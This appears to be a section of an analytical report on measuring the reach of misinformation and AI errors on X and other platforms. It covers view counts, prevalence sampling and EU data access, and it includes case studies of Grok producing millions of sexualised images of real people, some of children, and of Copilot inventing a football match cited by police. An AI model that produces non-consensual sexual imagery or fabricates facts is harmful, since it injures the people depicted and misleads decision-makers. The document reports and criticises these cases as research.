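An ordinary post usually gets far fewer views than its author has followers. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) divided views by followers for millions of posts in two collections, one about the war in Ukraine and one about the 2024 US election. The median post without a link had 0.246 views per follower in the first collection and 0.056 in the second. For posts linking to news outlets, the medians were 0.033 and 0.012. Using follower counts as estimates would therefore overstate the views of these median posts by a factor of 4 to 83.

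Adding up follower counts for every post inflates the number of people even more, because it counts the same followers each time. An account with 10,000 followers that posts twenty times adds 200,000 to the total, even if the same few hundred people see every post.

For a viral post, though, the author's follower count underestimates views. About half the posts that X considers for a user's feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can reach far more people than follow its author. If the man with the blocked drain has 200 followers and his screenshot gets 900,000 views, his follower count is too low by a factor of 4,500. Adding the followers of everyone who reposted it would narrow the gap, but only for reposts the researcher can find.

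These errors partly cancel in a large total. In Li and Gao's collection, the median follower count (194) was more than eleven times the median number of impressions (17), but the average follower count (4,451) was only about twice the average number of impressions.

Multiplying followers by a typical number of views per follower is an unreliable correction. In Galeazzi and colleagues' data, the ratio of views to followers spans nine orders of magnitude and is roughly log-normal, with a few very high values pulling the average far above the median. If the natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 2, which is plausible for so wide a range, the average is about 7.4 times the median, and an analyst who used the median would badly underestimate the total.

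The ratio also depends on the account and the kind of post. Donald Trump's median post had 0.132 views per follower and Kamala Harris's had 0.030. Galeazzi and colleagues think X's algorithm demotes posts with links to other websites, although they could not inspect it at work. If they are right, a screenshot of a chatbot's answer would get more views per follower than a link to a newspaper article about the same answer.

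### Scaling up from likes and reposts

Likes and reposts show that somebody saw a post, but multiplying them by an average ratio can underestimate how many people did. Li and Gao's collection had an average of 254 impressions for each repost and 54 for each like. The median post had 17 impressions but no reposts, so multiplying its reposts by 254 gives an audience of zero.

For posts that did get a reaction, the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on where the ratio came from. The posts with Community Notes that Slaughter and colleagues studied averaged about 1,400 views per repost. Using 254 views per repost would give them about 500,000 views each instead of 2.73 million. Applying 1,400 to the election posts would make the total more than five times too high.

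The result also depends on which reaction the analyst counts. Li and Gao compared low- and high-credibility posts that had drawn the same total number of reactions. The low-credibility posts averaged 3.7 reposts and 1.6 replies, and the high-credibility posts 3.2 reposts and 2.1 replies. Estimating views from reposts would make the low-credibility posts' audience look 16% larger than that of the high-credibility posts, while estimating from replies would make it look 24% smaller. Counting only reposts will make false posts that people share without comment look especially popular.

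A more elaborate approach estimates how much each person sees. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled how Italian Twitter users responded to politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, mostly before view counts existed. They assumed that

posts viewed this month = *a* × reposts made last month + *b*

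where *b* is a baseline that is the same for every user. They chose *a*, *b* and four other parameters to make the model's reposts match the real ones as closely as possible. In 54 of 55 months the model did better than simply assuming that everyone would repeat the previous month's reposts. The exception was March 2020, when COVID-19 struck Italy.

This is evidence that the model describes reposting, but Pisani and colleagues did not compare its views with recorded ones. A model could overestimate views, underestimate the chance of reposting each one, and produce the right number of reposts. Their model also covers only accounts that interacted with the politicians and outlets, so it leaves out people who read posts without reacting. It is more useful for comparing the likely effects of changes to the feed, which is its intended purpose, than for counting an audience.

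### Uncertainty in prevalence

A regulator may care more about the prevalence of false content, meaning its share of all views, than about one post. An outsider can estimate prevalence from a sample, but has to find the posts and judge which are false. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, measured how much uncertainty each step adds. Their data come from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in March and April 2025.

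The researchers searched for posts with about 100 keywords per language, on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. They then drew 500 posts per platform in each country, giving posts with more views a proportionally higher chance of selection. A junior fact-checker labelled every post, and a senior one independently labelled a fifth of them. The main measure of prevalence was

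prevalence = false or misleading posts ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

The researchers used a standard formula to calculate the sampling error, which comes from labelling only some of the posts. To account for labelling mistakes, they looked at how often a junior's label changed after the senior's review, then randomly relabelled the remaining posts at the same rates 500 times. To account for the choice of keywords, they repeatedly drew new lists at random from the original, so that some keywords appeared twice and others dropped out. They then combined all three sources of error in a million simulations for each language.

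| Platform | Prevalence, with sampling error only | Prevalence, with all three sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.1% (17.9 to 22.6) | 20.7% (14.8 to 26.9) |
| Facebook | 11.9% (10.2 to 13.9) | 14.0% (12.0 to 16.0) |
| X | 8.7% (7.3 to 10.4) | 9.3% (6.6 to 13.6) |
| YouTube | 6.8% (5.4 to 8.4) | 8.2% (5.7 to 11.0) |
| Instagram | 6.7% (5.4 to 8.2) | 7.6% (6.2 to 9.0) |
| LinkedIn | 1.3% (0.7 to 2.2) | 1.7% (0.9 to 2.6) |

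The brackets give 95% intervals. For X, the interval more than doubles in width, mostly because of the keywords. Correcting the labels mainly raised the estimates, since the juniors had missed false posts more often than they had wrongly flagged other posts. The uncertainty is even greater for a single platform in one country. On French TikTok, where the first estimate was 43.1%, the interval widened from 37.5–48.9% to 21.7–52.1%.

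Facebook's figure isn't necessarily more reliable than X's just because its interval hardly widened. The researchers had keyword lists only for TikTok, YouTube and X, so they could not test the effect of keywords on the other platforms, including Facebook. Even for those three, redrawing keywords from the list can't show what other keywords would have found. About half the keywords were ambiguous or associated with misinformation, which probably pushed the estimates up.

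These percentages also don't apply to everything on a platform. X's first estimate falls from 8.7% to 5.9% when the denominator includes all the labelled posts, including irrelevant ones, and the researchers had already removed much of the irrelevant material. If the posts covered by the main measure had a billion views on X, the interval of 6.6% to 13.6% would mean that 66 to 136 million of those views were of false content.

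Keyword searches are likely to work even less well for chatbot screenshots. The answer's words are inside an image, so a search of post text will miss a copy captioned only "look at this".

### Private messages

X's view count can reflect a little of the sharing that happens in private. If someone sends a link to an X post to a WhatsApp group, members who open it while logged in to X add to the count. Members without an account don't, and neither do people who see only a forwarded screenshot.

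Researchers can learn something about private messages from tiplines, numbers that people message to send suspicious content to fact-checkers. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research showing that different tiplines have few users in common and that new users keep sending items nobody had sent before. Tiplines therefore probably receive only a small part of what circulates.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same arithmetic works for tiplines. If one tipline receives 200 different false items, another receives 150, and ten appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 10, or 3,000. This assumes that every item is equally likely to reach each tipline. Popular items are more likely to reach both, which makes the estimate too low. The method also counts items instead of viewers, so an image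 received by a million people counts the same as one received by ten. A survey is probably still the best way to estimate the private audience of a particular answer.

### What researchers can demand under EU law

Platforms hold much better data, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to share some of it. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways to get access under Article 40. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. For data that isn't public, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks their credentials and can then require the platform to provide it. Either way, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher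 Data Access* tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough.

Public data would help a researcher find copies of a screenshot and add up their views, but it has been difficult to obtain. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* lists inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data among the obstacles in the first year. Amarasinghe and colleagues made formal requests under the Act for their prevalence study, but only LinkedIn provided random samples of posts.

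X has not yet completed the changes the European Commission required. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its transparency and give researchers access to data, and allowed six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). So the deadline is in January 2027.

The route to non-public data opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for data from TikTok that day. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the team learned of its rejection on 19 February, about 80 working days later. The application failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as researchers or sufficiently shown that they could keep the data secure.

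That team applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish one made the decision because TikTok's European base is in Ireland. The Irish regulator is responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran counted. In a 2025 survey by the regulator, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year. After the regulator published guidance in February 2026, the law firm Matheson noted in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data from a platform. In May, the European Commission was still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

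The law may soon help researchers estimate direct exposure too. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026, as a search engine. Researchers could now ask OpenAI how many accounts in the EU received a particular flawed answer. They could also ask X how many different accounts saw each copy of it, and how many saw more than one copy. They would then not have to guess the frequency on X, but they would still have to find the copies, and they could not tell which ChatGPT users also saw the answer on X.

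## Four counts of Grok's sexualised images

Researchers could count one kind of flawed output on X without the company's help, because Grok posts its replies in public. In December 2025 xAI let people on X edit pictures by asking Grok in a reply. Many users asked it to sexualise photographs of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, and Grok posted the results in the same conversation.

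The surge began on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns both companies, shared a picture of himself that Grok had altered. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times report, that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. On 8 January X limited the feature to paying users. The following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

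### What each count measured

Three groups and one researcher estimated how many of Grok's public images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces them. Conger and colleagues ran AI models on a much larger set of images. The research group AI Forensics published its figures early in the surge, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted Grok's posts over a single day.

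| Count | Images examined | Dates | What qualified | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, sampled from 4.6 million | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | Men, women or children in sexual poses, revealing clothing or similar | AI-assisted analysis | 65%, or 3.0 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, applied to 4.4 million | 1 to 7 January, applied to 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
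| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | Published 5 January | People in minimal attire | Google's Gemini, at least for ages | 53% |
| Oh | Grok's posts over 24 hours | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | Not reported | About 6,700 an hour |

### How much chance could change the totals

CCDH examined one image in 231, so each image in its sample represents 231 on X. It found 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of 23,338. Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For something this rare, the standard error of the count is close to the square root of the count, or about 10. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 81 to 121 images in the sample, which scales up to roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images on X.

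The same calculation gives a proportionally much narrower range for all sexualised images. CCDH found 12,995 of them, 65.0% of the sample, with a 95% interval from 64.3% to 65.6%. The total therefore lies between about 2.97 and 3.03 million, a margin of 1%, compared with 20% for the images of children. CCDH would have needed a sample four times as large to halve the margin for the images of children.

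These intervals cover only sampling error. They leave out the classifier's mistakes, which matter most for the images of children, as they did for ChatGPT users in distress. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other images as showing children and nobody checked them, those mistakes alone could account for all 101.

Writers who repeat the estimate often drop the uncertainty. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range. Vergnolle also changes the category. CCDH counted sexualised images of children, which could include pictures that don't meet a particular country's legal definition of abuse material.

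AI Forensics reported that 2% of Grok's images showed people who looked 18 or younger, four times CCDH's 0.5%. The two figures are compatible because AI Forensics counted everyone who looked that young, including 18-year-olds and people in ordinary clothes, while CCDH counted only sexualised images of children.

### Why the estimates differ

CCDH's total is about 1.2 million higher than Conger and colleagues' total, a gap roughly forty times CCDH's margin of sampling error. About a million of that gap arises because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

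The dates explain some of the remaining difference. CCDH's period started two days earlier and included about 200,000 more images. If 43% of those were sexualised images of women, as in CCDH's whole sample, they would account for about 90,000 of the difference. That leaves around 100,000 images, or 2% of everything Grok posted, and rounding could explain much of that.

AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43%. The three groups' headline figures range from 41% to 65%, but their figures for women are surprisingly close, at 41% to 43%.

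The match is probably partly luck. "Minimal attire" would include a swimmer on a beach and exclude a fully dressed person in a sexual pose. AI Forensics also published on 5 January, so its sample can't include the last days of the surge. Still, the agreement is fairly good evidence that none of the three shares for women is badly wrong. It is especially reassuring about CCDH's share, because CCDH campaigns on the issue and Musk sued it in 2023 over an earlier report on X.

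Conger and colleagues sampled images from 1 to 7 January, but their estimate also covers 31 December and 8 January, to which they applied the same 41%. If those two days produced an average number of images, and only 31% were sexualised images of women, the true total would be about 100,000 lower. Sampling error from 525,000 randomly chosen images would put the estimate off by only about 6,000.

The choice of dates affects rates even more than totals. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts CCDH's total into 190 images a minute. If CCDH had started counting a week earlier, when Grok was posting far fewer images, the total would have risen by at most about 10% but the rate would have fallen by roughly a third.

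Oh's figures are the hardest to fit with the others. Oh's rate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is well below CCDH's rate of about 11,400, yet Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, the highest share of the four. If the 85% applies to the same day, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, while Conger and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 20,000. Perhaps 5 January was a quiet day, Oh's collection missed many posts, or the 85% came from a different period.

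Oh also found that five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new images an hour, which makes Grok's output look about 85 times as large. But the figure for the other websites covers only images that undress people, while Oh's figure for Grok also includes suggestive images, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

Some sources introduced errors when they repeated the counts. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for 24 hours, which is too low by a factor of 24. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes all of CCDH's three million images as non-consensual. CCDH classified the images by what they showed, which can't establish whether the people shown had consented.

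### A later count with more human checking

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) came closer to measuring consent. The researchers collected about two million of Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X imposed its restrictions. They used ten accounts to fetch the latest replies at random times of day. Grok produced an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and 50,041 of those could still be analysed.

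An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user appeared to have asked for sexual imagery of a real person and Grok appeared to have complied. An annotator then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the rate to 2.94%. The researchers caution that users' wording is only a rough guide, since they couldn't verify who anyone was or whether the person depicted had agreed.

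Without the human review, the estimate would have been 5.3%. The review changed the result by more than two percentage points, whereas sampling error was only about 0.15 points either way. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or whether it showed a real person.

This 3% isn't comparable with CCDH's 65%, so the two figures don't show that X's restrictions removed 95% of the problem. CCDH counted images of anyone in revealing clothing, even if no user had explicitly asked for a sexual image. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether the rate went up or down. Their results do show that Grok was still producing such images after X had promised to stop them.

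### From images to viewers

All four January estimates count images, not viewers. To estimate total views, CCDH could have searched for the most viewed posts and counted their views individually, then added up the views of the other posts in its sample and multiplied that sum by 231.

If the sexualised images averaged 200 views each, three million of them would have had 600 million views. Those views would represent 200 million people if each person saw three of the images, but 30 million if each saw twenty. The true number per person could be high, because a user who looked through Grok's replies during the surge might have seen dozens of these images in a few minutes.

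Even an exact figure from X would leave out copies shared elsewhere, such as in private messages. The January counts also omit images that people made privately in Grok's app, some of which may have circulated too.

The later study, by Fontana and colleagues, doesn't fill this gap because it did not measure resharing. The researchers list the spread of such images as a subject for future research. In late 2025 they had asked X for access to public data under the Digital Services Act, and X refused. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent.

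### Counting the people in the pictures

The number of people depicted may be a better measure of this incident than the number of viewers, because a sexualised image harms the person in it no matter how few people see it. Ten such images of each of 100,000 women would harm far more people than a million images of one celebrity, although the total number of images would be the same.

The number of images alone isn't enough to work out the number of victims. The Star describes a 23-year-old student who woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to alter the same photograph of her. Those requests produced two images but had one main victim. Conger and colleagues mention an older case, Mr. Deepfakes, where researchers had counted both videos and people. The forum for fake sexual videos, which has since closed, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or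 about 11 videos per person. At that ratio, the 1.8 million images of women would depict about 160,000 women. But users of X could target anybody whose picture they came across, so the ratio may have been very different. The number of victims would be 1.8 million at one image each and 18,000 at a hundred each.

Fontana and colleagues recorded whom Grok depicted in the 1,526 conversations they confirmed. They made 1,822 entries, one for each person targeted in each conversation, and 81% of the entries were for people who appeared to be women. The entries cover fewer than 1,822 different people because some people were targeted in more than one conversation. The two most frequent targets, both celebrities, each appeared in 28. The entries also can't show how many victims were private individuals, because the AI model put 23% of entries in that category but identified people's public roles correctly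 in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked.

The people who requested the images are easier to count, because each request comes from an account. The 1,526 conversations involved 839 users. About a fifth of them made more than one such request, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users made 20% of the requests in this sample, which X could have stopped by suspending their accounts, provided they didn't open new ones.

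An analyst could estimate the number of people depicted by looking for repeats in a random sample. Suppose that there are *M* sexualised images, that each shows one person, and that every person appears in *k* of them. A random sample of *n* images should then contain about

matching pairs = (*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2) × (*k* − 1) ÷ *M*

where a matching pair is two images of the same person. The 12,995 sexualised images in CCDH's sample form about 84 million pairs. If 56 of those pairs matched, *k* would be about 3, and the three million images on X would depict about a million people. If none matched, most people had probably appeared only once.

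A few people who appear in many images can distort this method's estimate. One celebrity who appeared in 10,000 of the three million images would produce more than 900 matching pairs, enough to push the estimate below 100,000 people even if nearly everyone else appeared only once. The analyst would have to count famous people separately and apply the formula to the rest.

None of the four January counts gives the number of people depicted, and neither do Fontana and colleagues. One likely reason is that checking whether the same person appears more than once means comparing thousands of faces in sexual images, which further intrudes on people who never agreed to appear in them. Another is that many victims are private individuals whom outsiders can't identify. X could make a rougher count by listing the accounts whose photographs users had asked Grok to alter. The list would miss people whose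 pictures someone else had posted, but X could also use it to notify the account holders.

### What regulators have decided

Authorities in countries including Britain, India and Malaysia opened investigations in January. OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) also mentions Brazil and California. The authorities' legal questions are often about what a company did to prevent harm, or whether it had permission to use someone's picture, so a regulator can find a breach without knowing how many images there were.

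Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, investigated whether the companies had obtained "valid consent" to use people's personal information in deepfakes (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*). In June he concluded that the deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). Consent is up to each person depicted, so one victim could be enough for a violation, and the size of the audience would affect only how serious the violation was.

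The British regulator, Ofcom, is still investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected users from it, in a case it opened on 12 January. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), gives no number of images, viewers or victims. In February Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and announced an audit in which its staff would test X and Grok using their own accounts. Such a test can show whether Grok still makes these images, but not how many people have seen them.

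On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding against X, but it can ultimately fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok was still generating sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. The article doesn't make clear whether Ofcom or Reuters established this.

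The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, the Commission said that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. It is investigating, among other things, whether X assessed those risks before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI tools for making such images took effect in the same week that Vergnolle's article was published. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should first enforce the law it already has.

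The European Commission uses audience figures in other cases. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, says that millions of the ads had generated "billions of impressions" in the EU. An equivalent figure for Grok would require X's view data for the images, including any X has since removed.

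## Audience size and consequences of 112 AI-generated items in the UK

Even if a regulator had X's view data for every Grok image, it would still have to judge how much harm those views did. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed the audience and potential harm of 112 suspected AI fakes. Three of the four researchers work for Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The fourth, Peter Cunliffe-Jones of the University of Westminster, developed the model they used to assess harm. The researchers concluded that a large audience makes some kinds of harm more likely but does not guarantee any.

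### Which fakes entered the sample

The researchers searched Full Fact's website for articles from January 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI. They added a few from the charity's internal records and removed false matches by hand. The remaining 112 articles each became one item; 66 were about videos and 46 about images. Only two featured text written by a chatbot, so the study is weak evidence about written answers like the drain advice. The fact-checkers were certain AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in 13. In the other 66 they were less sure or did not assess it, sometimes because a human impersonator could have faked the voice.

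When picking posts, Full Fact favours claims that are spreading widely and claims that could affect people's lives. These preferences inflate the typical audience in the sample and the share of items that could do harm.

The effect on audience size is probably very large. In the sample, 22 of the 112 items (about one in five) had at least a million views, compared with about one in 5,300 reshared Facebook posts in 2020 and early 2021. The difference is about a thousandfold, though the comparison is rough because the platforms differ and an item in the UK study could have several copies.

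Suppose that 10,000 AI fakes circulate and 100 of them go viral, reaching a million views. If fact-checkers examine 20% of the viral fakes and 0.8% of the rest, they will publish 20 articles about viral fakes and 79 about others. Viral fakes will then make up a fifth of their sample but only 1% of all fakes. An analyst who knew what percentage of each group the fact-checkers examined could correct for this by giving each non-viral fake 25 times the weight of a viral one, but nobody knows the real percentages for Full Fact.

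### What the view counts cover

An AI-generated image of a protest in Turkey had the largest recorded audience, with more than 11 million views on X. A retired US general's post of an AI-altered picture of a shooting in Minneapolis had more than 9 million views, and one copy of a fake picture showing Jeffrey Epstein alive in Israel had more than 6 million. Other items had a few thousand.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues put the combined audience at "tens of millions". Their minimum figures add up to at least 46 million views, including 26 million for those three items. The researchers consider their figures an underestimate because platforms restrict access to data and much sharing happens in encrypted messages.

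That is probably right for views, but the study also describes the total as tens of millions of internet users, which doesn't follow without knowing the average number of views per person. The summary also places the views "across the UK", although the recorded figures include viewers in other countries and the three largest items were about events abroad.

View counts can also miss most of the people who heard about an item. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, but journalists covered it and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. Anyone who learned of the video that way had secondary exposure, though many presumably heard that it was fake.

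### Four questions about harm

Full Fact's staff assessed each item using Cunliffe-Jones's model, which defines harm as an "objectively verifiable" injury to somebody's interests. A false belief or a moment of fear doesn't qualify. The assessors asked four questions in order and ruled an item out at the first "no".

| Question | Items ruled out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim false in substance? | 17 | A fake picture of Venezuela's president in US custody, when he really was in custody |
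| Would it matter if people acted on it? | 19 | A sports car that survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Did enough people believe it? | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which commenters overwhelmingly recognised as fake |
| Could believers act on it, and might they want to? | 6 | A hurricane seen from above, shared mostly among people outside its path |

That left 46 items, or 41%, that could cause or contribute to harm. One was an image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital. It had more than 1.7 million views after Elon Musk shared it. No such attack had happened, and the assessors thought the image could help provoke violence against migrants. Another was a fake news article that used the name of Martin Lewis, a British financial expert, to promote a cryptocurrency platform.

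The study did not measure whether any of this harm occurred. For example, a fake image accused a man wounded in the Bondi Beach shooting of staging his injuries, and he received antisemitic abuse and threats. The assessors judged that the abuse could have damaged his health, but found no evidence that it had.

The third question ruled out the most items and may also be the hardest to answer. The assessors relied partly on people's replies to the posts, but someone who believes a video may scroll on without commenting. An independent study of the model had warned that such complex judgements could produce inconsistent results. The researchers reviewed their assessors' findings to make them consistent, but did not report how often the assessors had disagreed. Full Fact was also judging the importance of claims it had chosen to check.

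More than half of the 22 items with a million views had little or no potential for harm, which supports the researchers' main point that a large audience doesn't guarantee consequences. This doesn't show that audience size is irrelevant, because 59% of all the items had little or no potential for harm, and the study doesn't give the exact number among the 22. If it was 13, the share was the same for viral items as for the rest. If it was 12, viral items were slightly more likely than the rest to be harmful, and if it was 16, they were somewhat less likely. The two measures also aren't independent, because the assessors took audience size into account when they judged harm.

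### How many people it takes

The size of audience needed to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. A consumer boycott hurts a large company only if tens of thousands of people join it, whereas one person can carry out a violent attack. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of "Pizzagate", a false story that a Washington restaurant was hiding a child sex ring. Hundreds of thousands of Americans believed it, and in 2016 one of them attacked the restaurant.

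If one believer in a million would do such a thing, the chance that at least one will is about 10% with 100,000 believers, 63% with a million and more than 99% with five million. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people are reached, even though almost all of them are harmless.

In other cases, who sees the claim matters much more. Around 2000, few South Africans knew of an academic article arguing that HIV does not cause AIDS. But President Thabo Mbeki did, and he changed the country's health policy because of it, with disastrous results.

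### The invented West Ham match

An AI error reached a similarly small but powerful audience in Birmingham in 2025. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. On 16 October a safety advisory group convened by the city council advised against admitting any Maccabi fans. West Midlands Police had recommended this, mainly because of disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. In a later report to the group, the police wrote that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief constable twice told MPs that the claim had not come from AI, then admitted in January 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot had produced it.

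The dates suggest that a chatbot's mistake did not get the fans banned. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, explains that the group made its decision after spoken briefings. The mistake, about a West Ham match, first reached the group in the written report for a meeting on 24 October, eight days after the decision.

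Other AI-generated material did arrive before the decision. According to the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a police letter of 10 October made questionable claims about the Amsterdam disorder, some from an AI search. The police did not repeat the letter's errors at the meeting on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group then used the written report to reconsider the question from the beginning, and the ban remained. The police watchdog, the IOPC, goes further than Cooke and says the written report "underpinned the decision".

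The AI errors therefore helped to justify the ban and may have helped to cause it, but nobody has shown that the group would have decided differently without them. The police also had intelligence that some local people were planning to "arm themselves" against the visitors. Both Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee found that the police had been too ready to accept evidence against Maccabi's fans, and they could have been so without Copilot. Some of the errors had other origins, such as the claim that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, which the former chief constable called a "professional assumption".

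The direct audience for the West Ham error may have been a single person. In August 2026 the IOPC was investigating five people, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The secondary audience was some police officers and the members of the group, until someone leaked the report to the press. Many more people have since read about the match, but counting them would exaggerate how serious the incident was, because they mostly read about it as an example of an AI error.

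A developer that ranked errors by reach would probably have put this one near the bottom. Checking the claim before the meeting would have been far more useful than counting its readers afterwards. The inspectorate's final recommendations take that approach, calling for guidance that tells members of safety groups to declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

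### AI fakes among the most popular posts

Researchers who study many posts at once often measure engagement, such as likes and reposts, instead of views. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected more than 150,000 pairs of X posts and the Community Notes that users had proposed for them. They sorted the posts into real pictures or videos with misleading captions, edited ones and AI-generated ones. They then added up each post's likes, reposts and replies, and called it viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month, with separate rankings for images and videos. Their measure is

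virality share = category's share of viral posts ÷ category's share of all posts in the data

A virality share of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as among the rest. AI-generated content averaged 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos. Edited content averaged 1.02 and 1.13, and miscaptioned content 0.91 and 0.97. About 16% of the image posts were AI-generated, so a share of 1.56 means that AI-generated images made up roughly 25% of viral image posts.

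The virality share for a single month is unreliable because only about 20 of the roughly 2,000 image posts in the data each month are viral. If five of those 20 are AI-generated, the share is about 1.5, and one more would raise it to 1.8. The average is more reliable, since AI-generated content was over-represented in most months.

Chrysidis and colleagues collected view counts but left them out of the virality score, so a virality share of 1.56 doesn't mean that AI-generated images had 56% more views. Likes probably dominate the score, as the 2024 election posts that Li and Gao studied had nearly five likes for every repost. AI-generated posts also drew more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned posts did. If an AI-generated picture gets twice as many likes per viewer as a miscaptioned one, it could enter the top 1% with about half as many viewers.

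The study can't show whether AI fakes outperform true posts either, because it includes only posts that somebody considered misleading. For about 70% of the image posts, contributors never agreed on whether any of the proposed notes was helpful, so some of those posts may have been accurate.

### Multiplying exposure by effect

Neither views nor likes measure what a post did to the people who saw it. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated this in their study of vaccine posts on Facebook, published in the journal Science in 2024. They used experiments to measure how much reading various headlines changed people's stated willingness to be vaccinated, and used the results to predict the effect of other links. They then calculated

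impact = views × average effect per view

and added up the results for each type of content, which is how unflagged sceptical posts came out with 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. If a flagged post did twice as much harm per view, for instance, the unflagged ones must have had 92 times as many views.

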